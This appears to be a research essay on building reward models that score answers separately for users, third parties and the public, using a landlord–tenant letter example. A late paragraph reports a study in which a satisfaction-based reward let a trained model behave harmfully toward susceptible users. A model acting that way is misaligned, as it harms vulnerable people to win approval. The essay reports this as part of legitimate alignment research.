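The fourth premise often fails in practice. A landlord and a tenant may disagree about how likely a court is to uphold the landlord's claims, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The third premise is open to a moral objection. Suppose one coin toss decides whether the landlord and the tenant both do well or both do badly, and another decides which one of them does well. Each person has an even chance of doing well under either toss, so the theorem requires the social ranking to rank the two tosses equally. Someone who cares about equality could reasonably prefer the first toss.

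Even if all four premises hold, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Utility has no natural unit, so we can multiply the tenant's utility by ten, divide the tenant's weight by ten, and leave every ranking unchanged. Choosing letter B over letter A lowers the landlord's utility by 0.4 and raises the tenant's by 0.5. B is therefore better if a point for the tenant is worth more than 0.8 of a point for the landlord, but we can't tell from either person's preferences whether it is. Scoring both from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this, because a zero might mean losing a home for the tenant and a few months' delay for the landlord.

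When scores are learned from comparisons, their scale depends on how consistently people choose, because more consistent choices produce larger Bradley–Terry gaps. If landlords chose more consistently than tenants because they knew the law better, the landlords' scores would be further apart and would count for more in a sum with equal weights.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual training method largely sidesteps the question of how to combine people's preferences. They give each person's utility an explicit weight and add up the results, citing Harsanyi's theorem as support, and show how a developer could also cap the harm to an individual or group. But they too model choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a developer who estimated utilities from choices would still need a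 reason to think that a point of one person's utility is worth the same as a point of another's.

### Adding attributes for one person

Harsanyi's theorem relies on people's preferences. Attributes such as helpfulness and correctness have no preferences, so a weighted sum of them needs a different justification, even when only one person is affected. Suppose a user can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives either an answer that is helpful and correct or one that is neither. The second gives either a helpful answer that is false or a true one that is unhelpful. Both tosses have the same average score on each attribute, so a weighted sum can't represent a preference between them. But most users would prefer the first, because the second never produces an answer they can use.

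When only one person is affected, though, a developer can find such mistakes by offering choices. The user can say whether a shorter answer is worth a missing detail, since the same person loses the detail and saves the time. Neither the landlord's choices nor the tenant's can show how to weigh their interests against each other, because each would be choosing with someone else's interests at stake. Letter A also gives the tenant none of the landlord's gain. Letter B passes some of the landlord's gain on to the tenant as money, which is one reason the tenant rates it higher.

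### What explicit weights would add

Any single training signal has to weigh people's interests, so it may seem unfair to criticise these methods for doing so. A score puts letter A above, below or level with letter B, and each of these outcomes resolves the conflict between landlord and tenant in some way. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) make the general point that learning a reward function is a way of aggregating preferences.

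This is a good reply to anyone who wants a neutral score, but it doesn't make all methods equally good. Ge and colleagues also prove that the Bradley–Terry model and a broad family of related models fail basic axioms of social choice theory. Some signals, such as Borda counts, don't correspond to fixed weights on people's utilities. An explicit rule doesn't have to be a weighted sum either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even people who accept Harsanyi's sum as an ideal may often do better with other rules in practice.

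If a developer stated how much weight each group's interests get, people could dispute those weights. A tenants' group could object at once to a rule that a tenant's loss counts half as much as a landlord's gain, whereas it would have to work out how a weight of −0.4 on verbosity affects tenants before it could object to that. Testers could write pairs of letters in which the two interests conflict and check whether the reward model ranks them as the stated weights require. If the developer later added a dataset and those rankings changed, the same tests would show the change as an error.

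An explicit weight can still be unfair, and a single number would imply more precision than anyone has when comparing gains between people. A developer could state a range instead. If any rate from 0.5 to 2 landlord points per tenant point seemed defensible, the range would not settle whether letter A or letter B was better, because their ranking reverses at 0.8. A letter D that scored 0.6 for the landlord and 0.7 for the tenant would rank above letter A at every rate in the range.

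## A reward model with a separate score for each standpoint

A developer who wants to explicitly weight each person's interests needs a separate score for each person. A standpoint-indexed reward model would supply these scores, because the label on each head would specify both an attribute and a standpoint. Nobody seems to have published such a model, though several systems contain parts of one. The general design follows from the substitution test and from Coyne's advice to split annotation into separate pipelines, but the particular heads, questions and rules are an untested proposal.

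### Six heads instead of twelve

The user's wishes and interests need separate scores, so with third parties and the public there are four standpoints. Scoring correctness, helpfulness and harm from each would take twelve heads, but six are unnecessary. Correctness needs only one head because it doesn't depend on standpoint. An answer can harm a user's wishes only by failing to fulfil them, which the helpfulness score already covers. Third parties and the public don't need helpfulness heads if their harm scales extend past "no effect" into benefit. The money that letter B offers the tenant would then raise a score, which it can't do in a pass-or-fail safety check.

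Each of the six heads needs its own question:

| Head | Question for raters | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How accurate are the answer's factual claims? | 0 = all false, 1 = all true |
| Helpfulness, user's wishes | How fully does the answer give the user what they asked for? | 0 = not at all, 1 = completely |
| Helpfulness, user's interests | If the user knew all the relevant facts, how useful would they find the answer? | 0 = useless, 1 = extremely useful |
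| Harm, user | How badly could acting on this answer hurt the user? | 0 = severe harm, 1 = no harm |
| Harm, third party | How much worse or better off would this answer leave the tenant? | 0 = severe harm, 0.5 = no effect, 1 = great benefit |
| Harm, public | If chatbots gave answers like this to everyone who asked, how much worse or better off would other people be? | 0 = severe harm, 0.5 = no effect, 1 = great benefit |

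A high score is good on every scale. "Other people" in the last question excludes the user and the tenant, so nobody counts twice. The heads for the user's interests and for harm to the user overlap, but an answer can be both useful and risky, like the advice to use bleach on mould. If the two heads always ranked answers in the same order in a pilot study, the developer could merge them.

The fifth question names the tenant, so somebody has to decide which third parties to name. Being affected isn't enough reason to include someone. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) gives the example of a for-profit prison owner whose business depends heavily on a tool that predicts reoffending. The paper argues that the tool's designers needn't value the owner's perspective, because the system has no moral or contractual obligation to the owner. Similarly, a developer could reasonably leave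 out a removal firm that might profit if the tenant has to move. The paper also describes someone whose perspective should count even though the tool doesn't affect them.

### Collecting the ratings

The developer would randomly assign raters to three teams, one judging for the user, one for the third party and one for the public. Without random assignment, a difference between teams could come from who the raters were, for example if only tenants rated for the tenant. Every rater would see the same background facts, including the relevant law, and would rate accuracy as well as answer their team's own questions. The accuracy ratings from all three teams can then train a single accuracy head.

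Most answers need ratings from only one team, but some need ratings from all three. Otherwise, if the user team saw mostly homework questions and the third-party team saw mostly disputes, a difference between the heads trained on their ratings could come from the prompts rather than the difference in standpoint. Ratings of the same answers also show directly how often a change of standpoint changes which answer is preferred.

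The harm scales need common reference points, or adding the scores would make little sense. For example, the rubric could define a score of 0 for everyone as a loss about as bad as losing one's home. Some people will disagree with any such definition, but they will be able to read it.

Coyne points to a large literature showing that small changes in wording can substantially affect people's answers, so the developer should test several versions of each question. Asking raters to add a sentence about whom they had in mind would also help catch those who mistakenly answered from another standpoint. Some optional comments in the image study by Wang and colleagues already contained this information. For example, one rater suggested that Africans might take offence at a picture.

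### Training with missing ratings

The heads can share a network, as ArmoRM's do, with each head learning only from the answers that have a rating for it. The loss is

sum over heads k of (1 / N_k) × sum over answers rated for k of (w_k · f(x, y) − rating_k)²

where N_k is the number of answers rated for head k. Without the division by N_k, a head with 30,000 rated answers would influence the shared network about five times as much as a head with 6,000. The public and third-party heads would probably have the fewest ratings, so they would lose most.

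Freezing the network also prevents this, and training then takes little compute. But because the network was earlier trained on pooled preferences, its vector may contain little information about what is good for a tenant. The developer could check by training the third-party head with and without freezing the network and comparing its errors on new answers.

Wen and colleagues compared related designs for their reward model, Pragma-VL. Training the chatbot with a single-head reward model left its scores far below where they started. The chatbot improved slightly when the reward model had separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness and a small network trained afterwards to combine them. It improved more when the heads and the combined score were trained together. This is encouraging evidence for separate heads, but these heads covered two attributes rather than standpoints, and a standpoint-indexed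 model would use a stated formula instead of the combining network.

### Combining scores for each person first

The developer would combine the attributes within each standpoint before combining the standpoints:

S_s = sum over attributes a of v_(a,s) × r(x, y, a, s)

R = rule(S_user, S_third party, S_public)

The weights v for each standpoint sum to one and reflect how much each attribute matters to one person, which a developer can learn partly from that person's choices. The rule alone determines how much each person's interests count relative to other people's. A developer could therefore change the balance between wishes and safety in the user's score without changing the tenant's weight.

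Adding correctness to each standpoint's sum may count it twice. Raters who know the law have already given letter A a lower score for the tenant's standpoint because of its false claims. Setting a separate minimum for correctness would avoid this problem.

Weights within a standpoint can still matter a lot. Suppose letter A scores 0.9 for the landlord's wishes but 0.3 for the landlord's interests, because it could lead to an expensive lawsuit, while letter B scores 0.5 for wishes and 0.7 for interests. If wishes and interests count equally, both letters score 0.6 for the landlord, and letter B wins if the tenant has any weight.

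### Three rules for the landlord's letters

We can compare rules for combining standpoints using only the landlord's wishes and the effect on the tenant. Letter A scores 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second, and letter B scores 0.5 and 0.6.

| Rule | Letter A | Letter B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 70% on the landlord | 0.66 | 0.53 | A |
| Weighted sum, 50% on the landlord | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
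| Score of the worst-off party | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |
| Landlord's score, with a minimum of 0.3 for the tenant | Ruled out | 0.50 | B |

The first two rows give the same results as pooling ratings in the same proportions, but the developer has now chosen the 70% and can change it without collecting new ratings.

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain for one person can outweigh any loss to another. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) objects similarly to averaging attributes, because an average can hide one extremely low score. It proposes transforming each score before adding, so that improvements to low scores count for more. A simple way to do this for people is to take the logarithm of each person's score. With 70% of the weight on the landlord, the weighted sums of the logarithms are −0.76 for letter A and −0.64 for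 letter B, so B scores higher. Letter A would need a landlord weight above about 75% to score higher than B, compared with 56% for the ordinary sum.

The worst-off rule protects the tenant more strongly, but it depends only on the lowest score. It would choose letter B over a letter that scored 0.95 for the landlord and 0.49 for the tenant, because 0.49 is just below B's lowest score of 0.50.

A minimum lets the landlord's wishes decide among all the letters that treat the tenant well enough. For example, it would prefer a letter with scores of 0.80 and 0.35 to letter B, while the worst-off rule would prefer B. During training, the developer could enforce the minimum with a penalty:

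R = landlord's score − 10 × max(0, 0.3 − tenant's score)

Letter A then gets 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1, and letter B keeps its 0.5. This penalty applies to each answer separately, whereas the limit in Safe RLHF applied to the average across answers, which let harmless answers to other prompts make up for letter A.

The minimum of 0.3 and the baseline for measuring harm both need justification. If the tenant is a year behind on rent, even an accurate and lawful notice might score 0.2, and the minimum would then penalise every letter that could work. The rubric could instead measure how much worse off the tenant would be than after a lawful and honest letter. If the tenant's score is often wrong by 0.1, the developer might require a cautious estimate of that score, rather than the average, to exceed 0.3.

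Anthropic has published a rule of roughly this kind for its Claude models. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces the passage, which compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". The comparison suggests a minimum. In the same passage, though, Anthropic tells Claude, without giving any numbers, to act in the most beneficial way when interests conflict, which sounds more like a sum.

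Whatever the rule, the developer should set it before scoring any answers. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models judge travel plans for groups whose members wanted different things. Changing only the order in which the travellers appeared in a plan could move one judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale. When the judge stated a weight for each traveller, the weights changed between equivalent versions of a plan. On average, these changes explained only 2–7% of the variation in scores. But with eight travellers, they shifted one score in twenty by at least 0.38 standard deviations, enough to reverse some close rankings.

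### How to tell whether it works

Changing the standpoint should change the helpfulness and harm scores but not the correctness score. If the model has only one correctness head, that score can't change with the standpoint, so the developer has to check the teams' ratings instead. On answers that all three teams rated, their average accuracy ratings should differ by no more than chance would produce.

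The other scores also need to move in the right direction. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) tested three existing reward models, including ArmoRM, on identical answers with different descriptions of the user. All three changed their scores substantially, but one gave its highest scores when the user was distressed and vulnerable, and another gave its lowest. The paper treats any change as a fault, which is too strict for helpfulness, since the same answer can suit one user better than another. But the two models can't both be right, so adding "judge this for the tenant" to an existing reward model's input would be a poor way to get a score for the tenant's standpoint.

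The test must also include pairs on which people's interests really conflict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models picked the answer that suited a particular user 70–75% of the time without seeing the user's profile, because clear and constructive answers suit most people. A model that ignored standpoints could do equally well on pairs without such a conflict. The developer should report accuracy on conflicting pairs separately, and check whether the standpoint labels improve accuracy by comparing the model with one trained on the same ratings with the labels shuffled.

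Finally, ratings made on someone's behalf, which researchers call vicarious ratings, should match that person's own ratings. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) describes vicarious ratings as a way to break down disagreement by asking raters how others would rate the same item.

Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, show why the comparison is necessary. About 750 Americans judged political comments from YouTube, both for themselves and as they thought supporters of other parties would. This table shows agreement as kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance:

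| Judgments compared | General comments | Comments on abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans' own and Democrats' predictions of them | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Republicans' own and Independents' predictions of them | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| The two sets of predictions about Republicans | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Democrats' own and Republicans' predictions of them | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Democrats' own and Independents' predictions of them | 0.46 | 0.00 |
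| The two sets of predictions about Democrats | 0.44 | 0.57 |

On abortion, Republicans and Independents largely agreed about what would offend Democrats, but their predictions were no better than chance. A developer who checked only whether raters agreed would have accepted these ratings.

For the landlord's letters, the developer could ask tenants to rate some of the answers for themselves, using the same fact sheet. A tenant without the fact sheet might find letter A reasonable, which would make the outside raters appear wrong. The developer can then compare how well outsiders agree with tenants to how well tenants agree with one another. If tenants agree with one another at 0.60 and outsiders agree with them at 0.55, outside raters are good enough. If outsiders reach only 0.20, the developer should hire tenants.

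### Models with scores for raters and communities

In jury learning, the developer chooses which raters' predicted labels determine the model's decision, for example by reserving jury seats for women or Black raters. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries for detecting toxic comments. Their juries were more diverse than the original pool of raters, and using them changed 14% of the model's decisions.

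Jury learning specifies who the raters are, but not whom they are judging for. A jury of tenants might rate letter A as helpful if they were asked only "Is this helpful?" and took that to mean helpful to the user. The method could still supply the standpoint heads if each label also recorded the question the rater answered.

Two other systems vary the score by community. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) used votes on Reddit to learn which answers different communities prefer, and put the community's name in the model's input. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) learns how much each community values 19 attributes. For instance, a forum for historians valued long answers, and one about malicious compliance valued sarcasm. In tests on 45 Reddit communities, PrefPalette's average accuracy was 46.6% higher than GPT-4o's. Both systems learn what a community likes, but a landlords'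 forum could vote for letter A without anyone considering the tenant.

Personalised reward models score each response separately for each user, r(x, y, u). *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight personalisation methods. The simplest adds a user's ID to the prompt, and a developer could add a standpoint in the same way. But u identifies the person whose preferences the model predicts. With the landlord as u, the model would learn to favour letter A more reliably, which would make the tenant's position worse.

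### The closest trained systems

Three systems come closer to scoring effects on particular people. The model in *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) first predicts which group a possibly offensive text targets, and then how members of that group would rate it. This reduced the average error in predicting the target group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The model was less reliable at identifying the target groups. In 100 examples, it identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81%. Its final score is close to that of a third-party head, but it predicts whether people will be offended, not whether they will be worse off. Fleisig and colleagues also expect the model to have more difficulty with texts that set two groups against each other.

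*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) covers harms and benefits more broadly. Two trained 8-billion-parameter models list the people a chatbot's answer might affect and how it might harm or benefit each of them, with the likelihood and severity of each effect. A formula with 28 readable weights adds these up. The system classified unsafe prompts with an average F1 of 0.81, compared with less than 0.72 for competing systems.

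However, it judges whether answering a prompt would be harmful, so it can't choose between letters A and B. None of the 28 weights is for a particular person or group, though the framework could allow them. Because the developers fitted the weights to prompts labelled safe or unsafe, a benefit also counts for less than 8% as much as a comparable harm, so the money in letter B would barely affect the total.

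Zheng and colleagues' own method, DecompR, comes closest to a reward model with a separate score for each standpoint. It scores a travel plan separately for each traveller and adds the scores using weights fixed before it reads any plan. Travellers whose needs are harder to meet get more weight. In one of the paper's examples, three travellers score 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. Equal weights give a total of 0.72, but weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 give 0.55, which reflects how badly the plan serves the first traveller.

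Zheng and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter language model with this reward. On 650 new tasks, its plans scored 7.07 for overall group satisfaction, compared with 6.50 when the model was trained with a reward based on a single overall judgment and 6.17 before this training. DecompR was also the only one of four rewards that improved fairness among travellers. This is the best available evidence that separate scores for people can improve training. But DecompR also checks many facts with tools and code, and the experiment didn't test separate scores with equal weights, so it is unclear how much each part contributed. Its weights could also encourage travellers to exaggerate their demands.

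More importantly, every traveller is a user who has said what they want. The tenant has made no request and may never know that the chatbot was involved.

| System | Whose score it predicts | How it combines scores | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury learning | Each rater's | The developer chooses a jury | A record of whom raters judged for |
| ComPO | A community's | It doesn't | Interests outside the community |
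| PrefPalette | A community's | Learned weights on attributes | Interests outside the community |
| Personalised reward models | Each user's | They usually don't | Effects on anyone else |
| Fleisig and colleagues' model | The group a text targets | Average within the group | Interests, as opposed to offence |
| SafetyAnalyst | Everyone a prompt might affect | Published weights on kinds of effect | Scores for particular answers |
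| DecompR | Each traveller's | Weights fixed in advance | People who made no request |

### Cost and scarce data

Six questions per answer is only slightly more than usual, since HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer on five attributes. The extra work comes from having separate teams read each answer. With 10,000 answers and three raters per team, the user team alone would do 30,000 readings, and three teams would do 90,000. But many answers affect only the user, so the other two teams could read just 2,000 answers in which someone else has a clear stake, plus 1,000 others chosen at random. The total would then be 48,000 readings, 60% more than for one team. The random sample would give the heads training examples of "no effect" and show how many affected people the initial selection had missed.

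Training the heads needn't cost much. The developers of *IntelliAsk*, for instance, froze a 20-billion-parameter language model and trained only the heads.

Scarce data is a more serious difficulty. Dong and colleagues test adaptation to a new user with as few as 30 pairs of answers. A standpoint head has an advantage because it is trained on judgments from everyone who judged for that standpoint. But "third parties" covers tenants, neighbours, patients and former partners, and a head trained mostly on disputes between neighbours may do badly on evictions. The developer could include the affected person's role in the head's input and report errors separately for each role. Fleisig and colleagues faced the same shortage, since usually few raters belong to the groups a text targets.

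More data may not produce a large gain either. Kumar and colleagues trained reward models on about 1.4 million preference pairs, and adding the community's name improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the topic. They suspect the name was sometimes redundant, and standpoint labels might likewise add little when a prompt already makes clear whose interests are at stake. Specialised training can also damage other abilities. Dong and colleagues found that personalisation reduced performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%, so a standpoint-indexed model should have to pass those tests too.

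### Judging for people who are absent or unfamiliar

The YouTube study is a strong reason to doubt that raters can judge for people unlike themselves. But it was about opinions on divisive political topics, while the third-party question is about consequences. A rater who knows the law can work out that letter A might cost a tenant their home without predicting how offended the tenant would be. Raters will probably do worse with less familiar losses, such as what an eviction means for someone whose immigration status depends on a fixed address. For those cases, the developer needs raters who have been in that position, or at least needs such people to help write the fact sheet.

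Some affected people can't rate anything, including future tenants and people nobody has thought of. SafetyAnalyst suggests a partial remedy, because language models can list people a rater might overlook. The models that supplied its training data named more than ten affected parties per prompt on average. But if the final score is a sum, listing the tenant, the tenant's family and the tenant's children separately could count the same harm three times, so the developer should remove such overlaps before applying the rule.

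If people will never be available to give ratings, the developer can't check the scores predicted for them against their own ratings. The developer can still compare predictions with later outcomes, for example by finding out how often letters like A have led tenants to leave homes they had a right to stay in. Until someone does this, a score for absent people is an informed guess and deserves less confidence than a score that tenants have checked.

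### When one standpoint is enough

Many developers don't need a separate head for each standpoint. If an answer affects only the user, as with most algebra questions, the developer can specify in the rating instructions whether to judge it by the user's wishes or interests. One standpoint is also enough when the others would produce the same ranking.

A developer may also have good reason to serve one party. A tenants' charity could tell all its raters to judge from the tenant's standpoint, because its chatbot exists to advise tenants. Gordon and colleagues accept that collecting data for a single chosen voice can work if the developer can make the choice in advance and afford a new dataset. This approach becomes expensive if the choice changes. The charity would need new ratings if it began mediating between landlords and tenants.

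Clear instructions prevent mixing, but they don't protect people they leave out, and focusing on the user's satisfaction may not protect even the user. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the reward came from a judge that predicted user satisfaction. The paper concludes that this reward permitted but didn't force harmful behaviour towards susceptible users. Words of caution and plain refusals lowered the reward in every test environment, and advice to see a professional lowered it in two.

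A developer who is unsure whether to build a separate head for each standpoint could begin by naming one standpoint in the instructions and having raters also judge a few hundred pairs of answers from the other standpoints. Separate heads would be worth building if raters' preferences reversed clearly more often when the standpoint changed than when they judged the same pair twice from the same standpoint.
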